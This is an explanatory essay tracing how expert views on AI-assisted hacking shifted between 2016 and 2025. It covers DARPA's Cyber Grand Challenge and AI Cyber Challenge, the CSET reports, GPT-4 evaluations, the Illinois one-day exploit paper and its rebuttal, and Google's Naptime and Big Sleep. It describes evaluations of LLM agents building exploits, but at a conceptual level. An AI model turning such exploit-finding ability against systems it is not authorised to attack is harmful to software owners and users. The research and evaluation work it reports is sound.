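# How expert opinion on AI and cyber offense shifted, 2016–2025

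## What did the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge show, and what did experts conclude from it?

Security experts have argued for years over whether artificial intelligence (AI) matters for breaking into computers, and some of them changed their minds more than once between 2016 and 2025. The argument is hard to follow because it mixes three claims. The first is that AI can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner does not want. The second is that AI can carry out attacks without human direction. The third is that AI favors attackers over defenders. A person can accept any of these and reject the others. For example, a program might find thousands of flaws but not help anyone get through a company's network, and if defenders run it first, attacks could even become harder.

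The first large public test was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held it in Las Vegas in August 2016. A simple bug can illustrate most of the terms needed to follow the contest.

Suppose a programmer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and forgets to check the name's length. Shortly after those 64 bytes is the return address, which determines where in its code the program continues afterwards. A 200-letter name overwrites the address with junk, and the program crashes. This kind of vulnerability is called a stack overflow. Someone who finds it can choose the letters so that the new address leads to code they want to run, and that input is called an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix the program knows about it. The patch is a single line that rejects long names. Once the programmer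 publishes it, the flaw becomes a one-day (or N-day), which is publicly known but still present on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

In *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Jack Davidson (2017) drew this sequence as a timeline with a "window of vulnerability" that lasts days or months. The window can be longer. In explaining why it wanted machines to do this work, DARPA (2016) pointed out that Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed an estimated half million secure web servers, went undetected for nearly two and a half years.

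### The contest and its scoring

Mike Walker, a DARPA program manager, launched the challenge in 2013. It was modeled on capture the flag, a hacking contest in which teams break into prepared software and defend their own copies of it. The players were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, where each system ran on its own supercomputer, cut off from the outside world. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

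All seven machines received the same small network services, compiled, without source code. For each service, a machine could submit a patched replacement or a proof that the original was vulnerable. A proof had to either crash the service while controlling two specific values in the processor, which stood in for taking over a computer, or leak four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. It had only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system) and no file storage. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017), which built the third-placed machine, credited this simplicity more than anything else with making the contest possible.

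The contest left out much of a real attack. Security professionals call the sequence of steps from choosing a target to achieving the attacker's aim a kill chain. *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes among those steps delivering malicious code and moving from one infected computer to the next. In Las Vegas, the organizers handed out the targets and launched the exploits themselves. The machines acted without people, but only in the part of the chain that involves turning a flaw into a working exploit.

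The organizers described the scoring in detail afterwards, in an article by Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), *House Rules*. For each service in each round, a machine earned:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the machine's copy of the service still worked and how much a patch had slowed or bloated it. Security was 2 if no rival broke into that copy during the round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into. A perfect round on one service therefore earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 400 points, and a service that was down earned nothing, however well the machine attacked.

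Under this formula, a machine that did nothing still earned 200 points a round for each service that nobody had cracked and 100 for each one that somebody had. Every patch took the service offline for a round. Patching a cracked service therefore lost the machine 100 points once but gained it 100 in each later round that the patch held, while patching a service that nobody ever cracked lost it 200 points and gained nothing.

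### How the machines found flaws

The top three machines all combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for crashes. Symbolic execution means treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solving for values that lead the program down a given path. Each method helps where the other is weak. If the program with the name bug first required an eight-letter password, a fuzzer would almost never guess it and reach the faulty line, but symbolic execution could solve for the password. However, every branch in the code multiplies the paths symbolic execution has to consider, and in a large program the machine runs out of memory.

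So the builders had fuzzing and symbolic execution exchange results. The symbolic engine found an input that passed a difficult check and gave it to the fuzzer, which then repeatedly tested the code behind that check. David Brumley (2018) reported in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that his team's machine, Mayhem, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, though many of the fuzzer's finds depended on symbolic execution first getting past a check.

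Very little of this was machine learning. In *AIs as Computer Hackers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier stated that none of the 2016 teams used modern versions of it. Fuzzers like the finalists' keep the inputs that produce interesting behavior and mutate them again, an evolutionary method that CSET considers close to machine learning. But people had written the rules by which the machines searched, and Mayhem's builders said it could not teach itself anything beyond those rules. The contest is therefore evidence about automation, but only weak evidence, in either direction, about what learning systems would later do.

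### A winner that stopped playing

Team Shellphish published the final scores, along with a count of the services each machine had broken into, out of 82.

| Machine | Points | Services broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 |

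ForAllSecure, the Carnegie Mellon spin-off that built Mayhem, won the $2 million first prize even though its machine had effectively dropped out, though accounts differ on when. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) reported that Mayhem was out of action for about half the rounds. Its last successful attack came in round 49. fuzyll (2016), a blogger who analyzed the raw scoring data, wrote that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data.

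That prompted fuzyll to ask how a machine that never did anything would have fared. It would have scored 258,500 points and finished third, winning $750,000. Mayhem beat that score by 11,542 points. The round-by-round figures show that it had built its entire lead by the end of the first 30 rounds and scored very slightly less than the inactive machine over the other 66. A perfect machine would have scored 568,800 points.

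As fuzyll acknowledged, the calculation may overstate the idle machine's score. Some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and those would have worked on an idle machine. Team Shellphish ran its own version under a harsher assumption, that the idle machine would keep losing points on a service once anyone had cracked it. The idle machine scored 255,678, which was still enough for third place. The team also replayed the game with different patching strategies for its own machine, Mechanical Phish, which had patched almost everything because the team expected rivals to crack about 70% of the services. Mechanical Phish would have come second with no patches, and would have won if it had patched only after launching its own exploits.

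fuzyll took the idler's result as a sign of how hard the problem was, not that the scoring was broken. The results partly support this view. The organizers knew of at least one exploitable flaw in every service, but the seven machines between them proved flaws in only 20 of the 82. Had they proved more, an idle machine would have scored lower. The design of the final also helped the idler. In the qualifying round, the referees had attacked every entry with their own exploits, and a machine that returned a service unchanged scored zero. The organizers dropped this test for the final, and Price and colleagues conceded that keeping it might have given teams more reason to defend. The ranking is also a poor guide to skill at finding flaws. Xandra came second after breaking into four services, while Mechanical Phish broke into the most and finished third.

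The 20 successes were also mostly easy ones. According to a tally by Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, in the mailing-list thread Auto (2017), *DARPA CGC Recap*, the majority were stack overflows, like the name bug above, and at least five of the services had flaws that their developers had not intended. One find did impress specialists. Mechanical Phish proved a version of Crackaddr, a notorious bug from the mail program Sendmail that researchers had long used as an example of what automated analysis could not handle. Mechanical Phish also identified exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of bugs in its own code.

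### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker conference next door, where the organizers, LegitBS, had adapted the game so that a machine could play. Walker said that any finish other than last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (LegitBS, 2016). LegitBS added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

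This match is an unclear measure of Mayhem's ability. Participants told Vamosi on ForAllSecure's podcast, *The Hacker Mind*, that the network data reaching Mayhem had sender and receiver swapped. The human players noticed and corrected the error, but Mayhem could not interpret the data until one of its builders spent a night fixing the problem, so it had human help as well as a handicap. The tournament also used perhaps a dozen very hard programs, while the machine contest had used many easier ones.

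During the match, George Hotz, a well-known hacker on the winning team, found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but he struggled to exploit it. Mayhem then used a working exploit for the same bug against his team. The exploit changed the lowest byte of a stored address so that the program restored the wrong variables, then attacked again from that state. Brumley, who also mentored the winning team, thought machines had precision, brute force and scale, while people were better at abstraction, sensing where to look, and inventing new classes of attack.

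### Proof of principle, or a warning

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker said on the night that the contest gave "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight and hoped it would hasten the end of attackers' built-in advantage. But he also said, in the Department of Defense's news story *DARPA*, that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research system, that the bugs were less complex than real ones, and that a huge amount of engineering remained.

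With those limits, the contest was a proof of principle for finding flaws. It was weaker proof for defense, which was the point of the program. Mechanical Phish patched 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of the patches, ten because they broke the service and seven because they slowed it too much. However, the organizers found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

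Brumley argued from scale. In a separate study, his group had run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs, 250 of which gave an attacker a command line. He put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit, and compared this with the $145,000 a star hacker had earned for three exploits. The comparison makes Mayhem look better than it should, because the hacker's targets were fully updated web browsers, which are among the best-defended software. Still, the Debian programs were real software, unlike the programs in the contest.

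The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worried that attackers would use the same technology. In a post on the day of the final, it agreed that automated tools might help defenders, who must find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. But it feared a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, that could "discover new zero days to help itself propagate". Automated patching would be the natural defense, but many connected devices cannot receive patches, and makers stop supporting others after a few years. These devices had been safe mainly because attacking an unpopular thermostat was not worth a week of a hacker's time, and automation would remove that protection.

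This was the real disagreement between EFF and Walker, and the contest could not settle it because every service in the game accepted a patch within two rounds. Whether AI favors attackers depends heavily on how many real devices accept patches about that quickly.

EFF proposed that researchers meet and write their own safety guidelines, on the model of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. It did not ask for a ban or regulation. It granted that the 2016 tools posed little danger as built, since they worked only on DECREE and would need major changes to attack ordinary computers. It was concerned about later contests that might take on everyday software. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge again scored machines on finding and patching flaws, according to its scoring guide, AIxCC (2025).

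The sharpest reply came from Engadget's *Hacking and AI*, which dismissed the post as moral panic and the contest as "just a glorified bug-finding competition". It objected that people with bad intentions do not follow guidelines, and predicted that anything deserving the name of AI hacker would arrive around 2050. The objection about guidelines is reasonable, because a conference of careful researchers would not have restrained a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The rest of the reply is mostly unconvincing, because EFF had already said that these machines were harmless, so pointing out their limits did not address its worry about their successors. The article also gave no reasoning for its date.

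## Why did many analysts doubt, from 2020 to early 2024, that AI added much to attacks?

The 2016 contest left open whether machine learning would help attackers. In November 2020, Ben Buchanan and four colleagues at CSET gave a mostly skeptical answer. They expected it to improve some parts of an attack, including phishing and the search for vulnerabilities, but thought most attackers had no obvious need for it.

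### Why attackers could do without machine learning

CSET saw attackers as generally rational, adopting a new technique only if it beats the tools they already have. Those tools already worked well. Metasploit, a free program, offers thousands of ready-made exploits and helps users pick one that fits the target. The Russian malware NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage in 2017 with a common password-stealing tool and a vulnerability that was already public. It did much of this damage before most IT departments knew they were under attack, so a cleverer way of spreading would have gained its makers little.

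Learning systems also need examples, and attackers often have few. For instance, an intruder might want a program that disguises malicious traffic as a company's normal traffic. The program would have to learn from records of the normal traffic, which the defenders already have but the intruder can get only by breaking in. After breaking in, the intruder would no longer need much of what the program was meant to do.

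The remaining difficulty was how to score success. A learning system improves by raising some measurable number. A program that guesses passwords can use the number of accounts cracked, but most intrusions involve trade-offs that are harder to express as a number. CSET described Chinese hackers who wanted the plans of the C-17, an American cargo plane, and had access to far more files than they could copy without raising suspicion. They sent lists of thousands of files to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth stealing. It is hard to see what number a program could have maximized to make those choices.

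### Four kinds of learning

CSET sorted machine learning into four overlapping kinds and asked where in the kill chain each might help.

| Kind | How it works | Where it might help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Learns to classify things from labeled examples | Choosing which vulnerabilities to exploit, recognizing decoy computers |
| Adversarial | Learns by trial and error to beat another system | Fuzzing, getting past antivirus software |
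| Generative | Produces new text, sound or images | Phishing, disguising the attacker's communications |
| Reinforcement | Tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward | Moving through a network, sabotaging industrial equipment |

One supervised learning system used antivirus companies' data to predict which known flaws attackers were likely to use. Defenders using it could fix 76% fewer flaws than under the older severity scores and be just as secure. But an attacker could run the same system to pick a damaging flaw that defenders relying on it would ignore.

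Generative AI had the clearest early record of use in attacks. In 2019 a criminal used a clone of a chief executive's voice to talk an employee into transferring $243,000. CSET expected GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to help attackers write phishing emails in the style of someone the victim trusts.

In the long term, CSET expected the most from reinforcement learning, the method behind programs that had beaten top players at the board game Go. Researchers had already used it to train programs to move through simulated networks. Many of those programs needed complete knowledge of the network, and they required more computing power with every machine and exploit added. But some experts had thought victory at Go was a decade away, and it came in less than two years. CSET therefore thought it unwise to rule out a usable attack system within a few years.

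CSET also qualified its general judgment: if existing automation became less effective, or if "machine learning techniques become more accessible, this may change." It had made a conditional forecast about the near term and had never claimed that AI could not do these things.

Micah Musser, one of Buchanan's co-authors, then studied defense with Garriott. In *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser and Garriott (2021) expected machine learning to bring defenders incremental gains unless there were further breakthroughs. They counted a technology as transformative only if it lastingly reduced the number of threats needing a human response or meaningfully changed how defenders work. A filter that caught ten times as much malware while attackers sent ten times as much would not qualify, even though its users would be far worse off without it. Machine learning had been filtering spam and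 detecting malware for nearly 20 years without lowering the overall rate of attacks.

Neither report took a position on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. CSET had called the question too broad to be useful, because the advantage usually goes to whichever organization has the money and skill to use the tools well.

### The experts who were more worried

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, took the threat more seriously. They searched the research literature for ways AI could help an attacker, listed 33, and put 204 questions to 22 experts, half of them academics and half from companies and government agencies. The experts rated each capability from 1 to 7 on four qualities: profit (how much AI adds over other methods), achievability, harm, and defeatability (how easily defenders can detect or stop it). The researchers rescaled the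 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

threat = harm × ½(profit + achievability) ÷ defeatability

They counted any score above 1 as a significant threat. A capability with profit 0.8, achievability 0.6, harm 0.7 and defeatability 0.35 scores 1.4. If it were twice as easy to defeat, it would score 0.7 and no longer count as significant.

By this measure 23 or 24 of the 33 were significant (the paper gives both figures). Impersonation, for instance with a faked voice or face, ranked first, followed by spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) and the theft of AI models. Exploit development had the highest average score of any category, but that is not strong evidence that respondents were worried about AI finding vulnerabilities. The category had only two members, vulnerability detection and reverse engineering (working out how compiled software functions), and reverse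 engineering was industry's top worry. Industry respondents ranked vulnerability detection ninth, and it was not in academics' top ten.

The survey also had only 22 respondents. Mirsky and colleagues put the margin of error at about 20%, but this assumes a random sample, and some respondents worked at the same institutions as the researchers, including Microsoft and Purdue University. The survey is best read as a record of what some informed people feared in 2021.

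The respondents' view was closer to CSET's than the rankings suggest. They also did not expect malware that could find its own way through an organization's network in the near future, for a similar reason, that attackers lack data from inside the network. They disagreed with CSET more about which side AI would favor, as they thought it would help attackers somewhat more than defenders at most steps of an attack. The exceptions included spotting malicious code as it runs, where defenders can train their systems on their own network.

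### The first language models

Tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, supported the skeptics. OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test the model, and reported the results in the system card, a safety document included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to process at once, but it was poor at building exploits for them. It was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws or navigating networks, and worse at finding new flaws. OpenAI blamed the model's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could process. GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails, much as CSET had expected of GPT-3.

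More than a year later, OpenAI's results were still modest. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company gave the newer GPT-4o ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag tasks. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. When its first strategy failed, it often did not try another.

### The dispute over the 87%

In between, a University of Illinois group reported a very different result in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The group had built an LLM agent, a large language model that works in a loop with tools. It consisted of GPT-4 with a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search, connected by 91 lines of code. They tested it on copies of real software containing 15 known vulnerabilities. Given the public description of each flaw, the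 agent exploited 13, or 87%. To exploit one of them, a timing flaw in an online shop, it had to place a test order, note the details, then write and run a program.

The agent's 87% success rate includes every flaw it exploited at least once in five attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%), although it correctly identified five. Nine other language models exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions.

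Ten days later Chris Rohlf (2024) published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf, a security specialist, had commented on drafts of both CSET reports, so he was not entirely independent of the other doubters. His main objection was that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the US government's vulnerability database. He thought GPT-4 had probably fetched and run existing exploits, so he saw it as a clever scanner and the result as no evidence of a new hacking ability.

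This objection holds against the strongest reading of the paper. Fang and colleagues pointed out that 11 of the flaws (not necessarily the same 11) became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them, but it may still have looked up the answers. They published no logs that could show whether it did, and they withheld their prompts from the public version at OpenAI's request.

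However, Rohlf did not show that the agent had copied exploits, and one case counts against that explanation. He listed a vulnerability in Peering Manager, a network administration tool, as having no public exploit, but the agent exploited it. This is only one case, and the agent may have found a detailed write-up, but copying ready-made exploits cannot explain every success.

Rohlf proposed a better test, in which the model gets the description but no internet access. When he tried this on one flaw, GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. The result is fair evidence for that flaw, and it also shows that some descriptions contain too little information for anyone to write an exploit without examining the software.

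He also objected to the dataset. Thousands of vulnerabilities become public every year, and the 15 tested were ones the researchers could reproduce, which favors simple flaws in open-source software. Later work from the same university supports him. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) called the earlier test sets too limited and assembled 40 critical flaws in web applications. Given descriptions of the flaws and five attempts at each, the best agents exploited 13%. The drop from 87% does not measure how easy the first set was, because both the flaws and the agents had changed, but it does mean that the 87% should not have been read as a rate for vulnerabilities in general.

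The best agents in that later test worked in teams and had tools such as sqlmap, a program that automates attacks on databases. This fits a point from February 2024, when Rohlf (2024) complained in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the Illinois group had never compared the agent in an earlier paper with sqlmap and similar tools. He also noted that the agent had found only one flaw, a harmless one, on about 50 live websites chosen because they looked old and neglected. The April paper did include two standard scanners, which exploited nothing, but several of the flaws were of types that those scanners cannot test.

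The dispute over "autonomously" was partly about what the word means. Rohlf took it to mean that the agent could find vulnerabilities and devise exploits for them. He was right by that definition, and the researchers' own 7% result was the best evidence. They had also said that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The word was accurate in the narrower sense that nobody steered the agent while it worked. An agent that looks up an exploit, adapts it and runs it unaided could do real damage to anyone who has not installed the fix. But people had chosen the target and supplied the description, so the experiment covered only a small part of the kill chain.

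Rohlf's argument about the balance between attackers and defenders was weaker. He wrote that language models could help defenders by "orders of magnitude" more than they helped attackers, but he offered no measurements, even though he had just faulted the Illinois group for publishing claims without supporting data.

### Which doubts depended on the models

OpenAI's 2023 findings were about a particular model, and doubts based on such findings may not apply to the next one. Even GPT-4 soon exceeded the 7%. In June 2024, according to IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024), the Illinois group split the work among several GPT-4 agents directed by a planner. Without descriptions, the team exploited 53% of a set of 15 flaws in five attempts. The single agent had tended to stick with one type of attack, so part of its weakness came from how the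 researchers had organized the work.

By 2026 models could pass something close to Rohlf's test. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recent security patches and no internet access. It built working exploits for 8 of 18 patched flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. From another 21 patches, it built 8 exploits that took full control of a Windows computer. The patches gave it more information about where each flaw lay than a description would have, but it couldn't look up an exploit, and the targets were much harder than most of the 15 from 2024.

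CSET's point about scarce data partly reflected the technology of the time, because it assumed that attackers would have to train their own systems. GPT-4 came already trained, and a run of the Illinois agent cost $3.52, which is the kind of accessibility the escape clause described. That accessibility came through generative models, which CSET had mainly linked to phishing and disguise, before reinforcement learning had produced the attack system CSET considered possible. But an attacker who wants to blend in with a particular company's normal traffic still needs data from that network, which a general model does not have.

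CSET's objection about measurable objectives was always weakest for finding and exploiting flaws, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, as the referees' machines did in 2016. The objection is stronger against an AI running a whole intrusion, where someone has to decide how much risk of discovery a stolen file is worth.

The argument that ordinary tools are enough applies however good the models are. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password doesn't need a new exploit, even a cheap one. An attacker with a working exploit must still find vulnerable targets, deliver it and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that all of these steps took time and resources.

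## What did the demonstrations of 2024 and 2025 prove?

Many doubts about language models in early 2024 came from tests in which the models did badly. In four demonstrations between June 2024 and August 2025, models had better tools or more realistic targets. Google ran two, DARPA ran one as a contest, and a startup ran its system on live websites. All four mainly concerned the first of the three claims, which is about finding vulnerabilities.

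### Project Naptime

In April 2024 researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of tests whose results seemed to support the skeptics (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024). They generated small programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw, and asked language models for an input that would exploit it. Because they generated the programs at random, no model could have memorized the answers. Most models failed most of the tests, and the researchers thought models at the time were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defense. But they also found that models with more coding ability scored better.

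Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, argued that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. A human researcher would form a guess, test it and adjust.

Their system, Naptime, let a model work in the same way. It provided a tool for looking up parts of the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger for watching the program run. When the model reported success, the system checked by running the input itself. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the model could make up to 20 separate attempts. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, scored as follows, where 1.00 is perfect:

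| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Google advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. The first score is for one attempt and the second is for at least ten, but the table shows that tools led to much higher scores on the buffer overflow tests even with the same number of attempts.

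The memory corruption result is weaker than Google's headline figure, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand found that some of the test programs crashed on any unexpected character, an easy solution that Meta had not intended. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. With a single attempt, tools helped GPT-4 Turbo only slightly, and Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro did a little worse with them than without. Much of the gain on these tests therefore came from combining tools with repeated attempts, which is fair when a computer can tell which attempt succeeded.

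Even the wording of the prompt affected scores. Meta did not mention in its prompt for the buffer overflow tests that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added an instruction to find and exploit one, the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

A low score on such a test thus partly reflected how the test was set up. This weakened negative results from studies that demanded a single immediate answer, but it matters less for OpenAI's poor results for GPT-4o, which had ten attempts at each task. Meta did not change its overall view that summer. Its next edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), found that the company's new Llama 3 405B beat the other models at exploitation but had no breakthrough ability.

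The main objection to Naptime is that it was tested on tiny programs, each certain to contain a flaw. This left out the hardest part of the job, which is working out where in a large system to look. Glazunov and Brand themselves said that much of security research consists of this work, and they thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would affect researchers' daily work.

### Big Sleep

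Google's next experiment used real software. Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and the AI company Google DeepMind. In November 2024, Project Zero announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

To narrow the search, the team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code, along with its description, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. Attackers often exploit variants, flaws that closely resemble ones already fixed, because a programmer who makes a mistake in one place may have made it in another.

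The flaw concerned a number that identifies a column in a table. Column numbers are normally zero or higher, but SQLite uses −1 to mean the row's own ID. One function did not allow for −1, so it calculated a negative position in a short list and wrote to memory before the start of the list. The version that the agent tested contained a check that stopped the program at this point. Released versions leave out such checks, so the bad write would corrupt an address that the program used moments later.

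The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, first tried a test that failed because it needed a missing component. It looked for a built-in feature to use instead, then triggered a slightly different bug from the one it had suspected. It explained the problem clearly only after the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

Fuzzers had been testing SQLite for years but missed this flaw, partly because of how they were set up. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, tested SQLite without the affected extension. Another setup used an older copy of the function that did not have the bug. The team then spent 150 hours of processor time running a common fuzzer, AFL, on a program that contained the flaw, and still found nothing. AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code, but reaching this code was not enough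 to reveal the flaw. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most random changes to a query make it invalid.

This comparison does not establish that the agent was better than fuzzing. The team thought a fuzzer written for that target would probably be at least as effective. It also described one successful run without saying how many had failed, so the success rate is unknown.

Google claimed a narrower first than many headlines suggested. The team believed that nobody had yet publicly shown an AI agent finding a "previously unknown exploitable memory-safety issue" in popular software. ITPro reported that Google had acknowledged that AI tools had already found other kinds of vulnerability. Team Atlanta, a contestant in DARPA's new competition, had found a less serious bug in SQLite that August, which gave Google the idea of testing the same program.

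In July 2025 Google made a bolder claim about another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that the flaw had been known only to attackers, who were about to use it, and that this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group, not the agent, had found traces of a planned zero-day attack. The group could not identify the flaw, so it passed the clues to colleagues, who used the agent, Big Sleep, to find it.

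That is arguably a more useful result than the 2024 find, because Google said attackers already had the flaw. It is also harder to check. Google would not name the attackers or describe the clues, so outsiders cannot confirm that Big Sleep found the same flaw the attackers had. Accounts of the flaw's severity differ. Walker called it critical, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rated it one step lower because an attacker would need fairly special conditions. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, noted that the developers described it mildly, as an error that might let a program read past the end of a list, while Google warned that attackers could run their own code. According to Google's timeline, the developers had a fix within two days, but it protected only those who installed it.

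### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran many systems on the same code. As in 2016, the contestants were cyber reasoning systems, but this time the targets were real open-source programs and the systems could use commercial language models. The organizers planted most of the flaws. They modeled many of these on old, publicly known flaws, but wrote new versions so that a model could not simply recall the answer from its training.

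Nearly 40 systems entered the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024. They searched altered versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel and SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite. Seven teams advanced to the final, held a year later.

The fullest account of the final is by Zhang, Park and colleagues, in *SoK* (2026). They had the organizers' data and all seven systems' code, but some of them had been involved in the competition, including Taesoo Kim of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organizers. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a vulnerability up to two. A crash was enough for a proof, which was a lower standard than in 2016.

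Two sets of percentages have been published for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides by program manager Carney, reported that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%. The counts of flaws found and patched are the same, but according to an editor's note on the page, a review established that there had been 63 planted flaws, not 70. The page's main text wrongly calls the 68% a share of the flaws identified; that share would be 80% (43 of 54).

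The organizers had planted the 54 vulnerabilities, which some reports have wrongly presented as new ones in the world's software. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. Many of these would only crash a program or exhaust its memory. Of the ten in programs written in C, two were buffer overflows, which can let an attacker take control.

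According to Carney's slides, DARPA's average of about $152 per task is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on whether a bug report was valid, or a bundle linking these together. It is therefore not the price of a new vulnerability, although DARPA compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. That figure is too high for a single team, because all seven searched the same code.

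#### Language models, fuzzing and engineering

To see what the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues looked at what ordinary fuzzers could find on their own. Running in parallel, the fuzzers could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzers could not, so fuzzers alone could have found roughly 60% of what the systems found.

Zhang and colleagues credited the other 22 mainly to language models. Nobody reran the contest without the models, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one. One team used only parallel fuzzing and language models and still found several of the flaws that fuzzing missed. Finding those flaws also tended to require understanding the code. Some could be reached only through input in a complex format, such as a form embedded in a PDF, and a fuzzer making random changes would almost never produce valid input.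 A model could read the code, work out the format and write a small program to generate the input. The models still failed on two flaws in curl, a data transfer tool, that required working through encryption or similar calculations without a mistake.

Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the system received a recent code change and had to find the flaw that the change introduced. The changes with planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, in projects of up to 4.9 million lines. Big Sleep had also started from code changes. Searching a recent change is a realistic way for developers to check their own work, but it is much easier than searching a whole program.

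The ranking depended more on engineering than on AI. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, largely because its system kept working for the whole contest. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The second- and third-placed systems stalled partway through, probably because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system stopped when its main computer ran out of memory. Another team did very well at finding flaws but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 spent.

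Patching was less reliable than the count of 43 might suggest. When Zhang and colleagues tried two general patching agents on the planted flaws, about two-fifths of the patches passed every automatic check but failed human review. Some stopped the crash without correcting its cause, and others changed what the program did. The contest systems made the same kinds of mistakes, though mostly less often.

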